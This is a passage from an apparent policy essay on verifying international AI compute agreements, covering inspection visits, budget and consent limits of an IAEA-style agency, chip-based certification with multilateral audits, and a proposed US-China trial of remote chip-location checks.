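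Automatic visits would have drawbacks too. If 200 sites each produced one false alarm every two years, staff would have to handle about two a week. Hosts would soon complain and might demand a vote before each visit. Inspectors who lived near the largest sites could check most alarms without a formal visit, and would also help with the 28-hour problem. India's guards in Korea learned more from living beside the prisoners than visiting inspectors could have.

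The board could still slowly weaken the system by refusing to approve funding or a new director. The treaty could keep the old budget and director in place until the board agreed on new ones, but it could not force a host to let inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the same limit for any AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which depends on states' consent and has no enforcement power.

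*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a related combination, in which chips would certify most activity and a multilateral body would carry out audits when someone disputed the result. It also cites a 2025 proposal by Robinson for the United Nations to convene an agency by 2028, beginning with immediate talks between the United States and China. That date looks optimistic for the chip-based part because much of the technology is still unbuilt.

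The two governments could test the basic idea on something smaller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote checks on where exported chips are, followed by investigations of suspected violations, and suggests that experience with them could help future AI agreements. So far the plan is meant to enforce American export controls, and China has little reason to welcome it in that form. A joint trial would have to include some data centres in the United States and allow Chinese inspectors to investigate suspected violations there.
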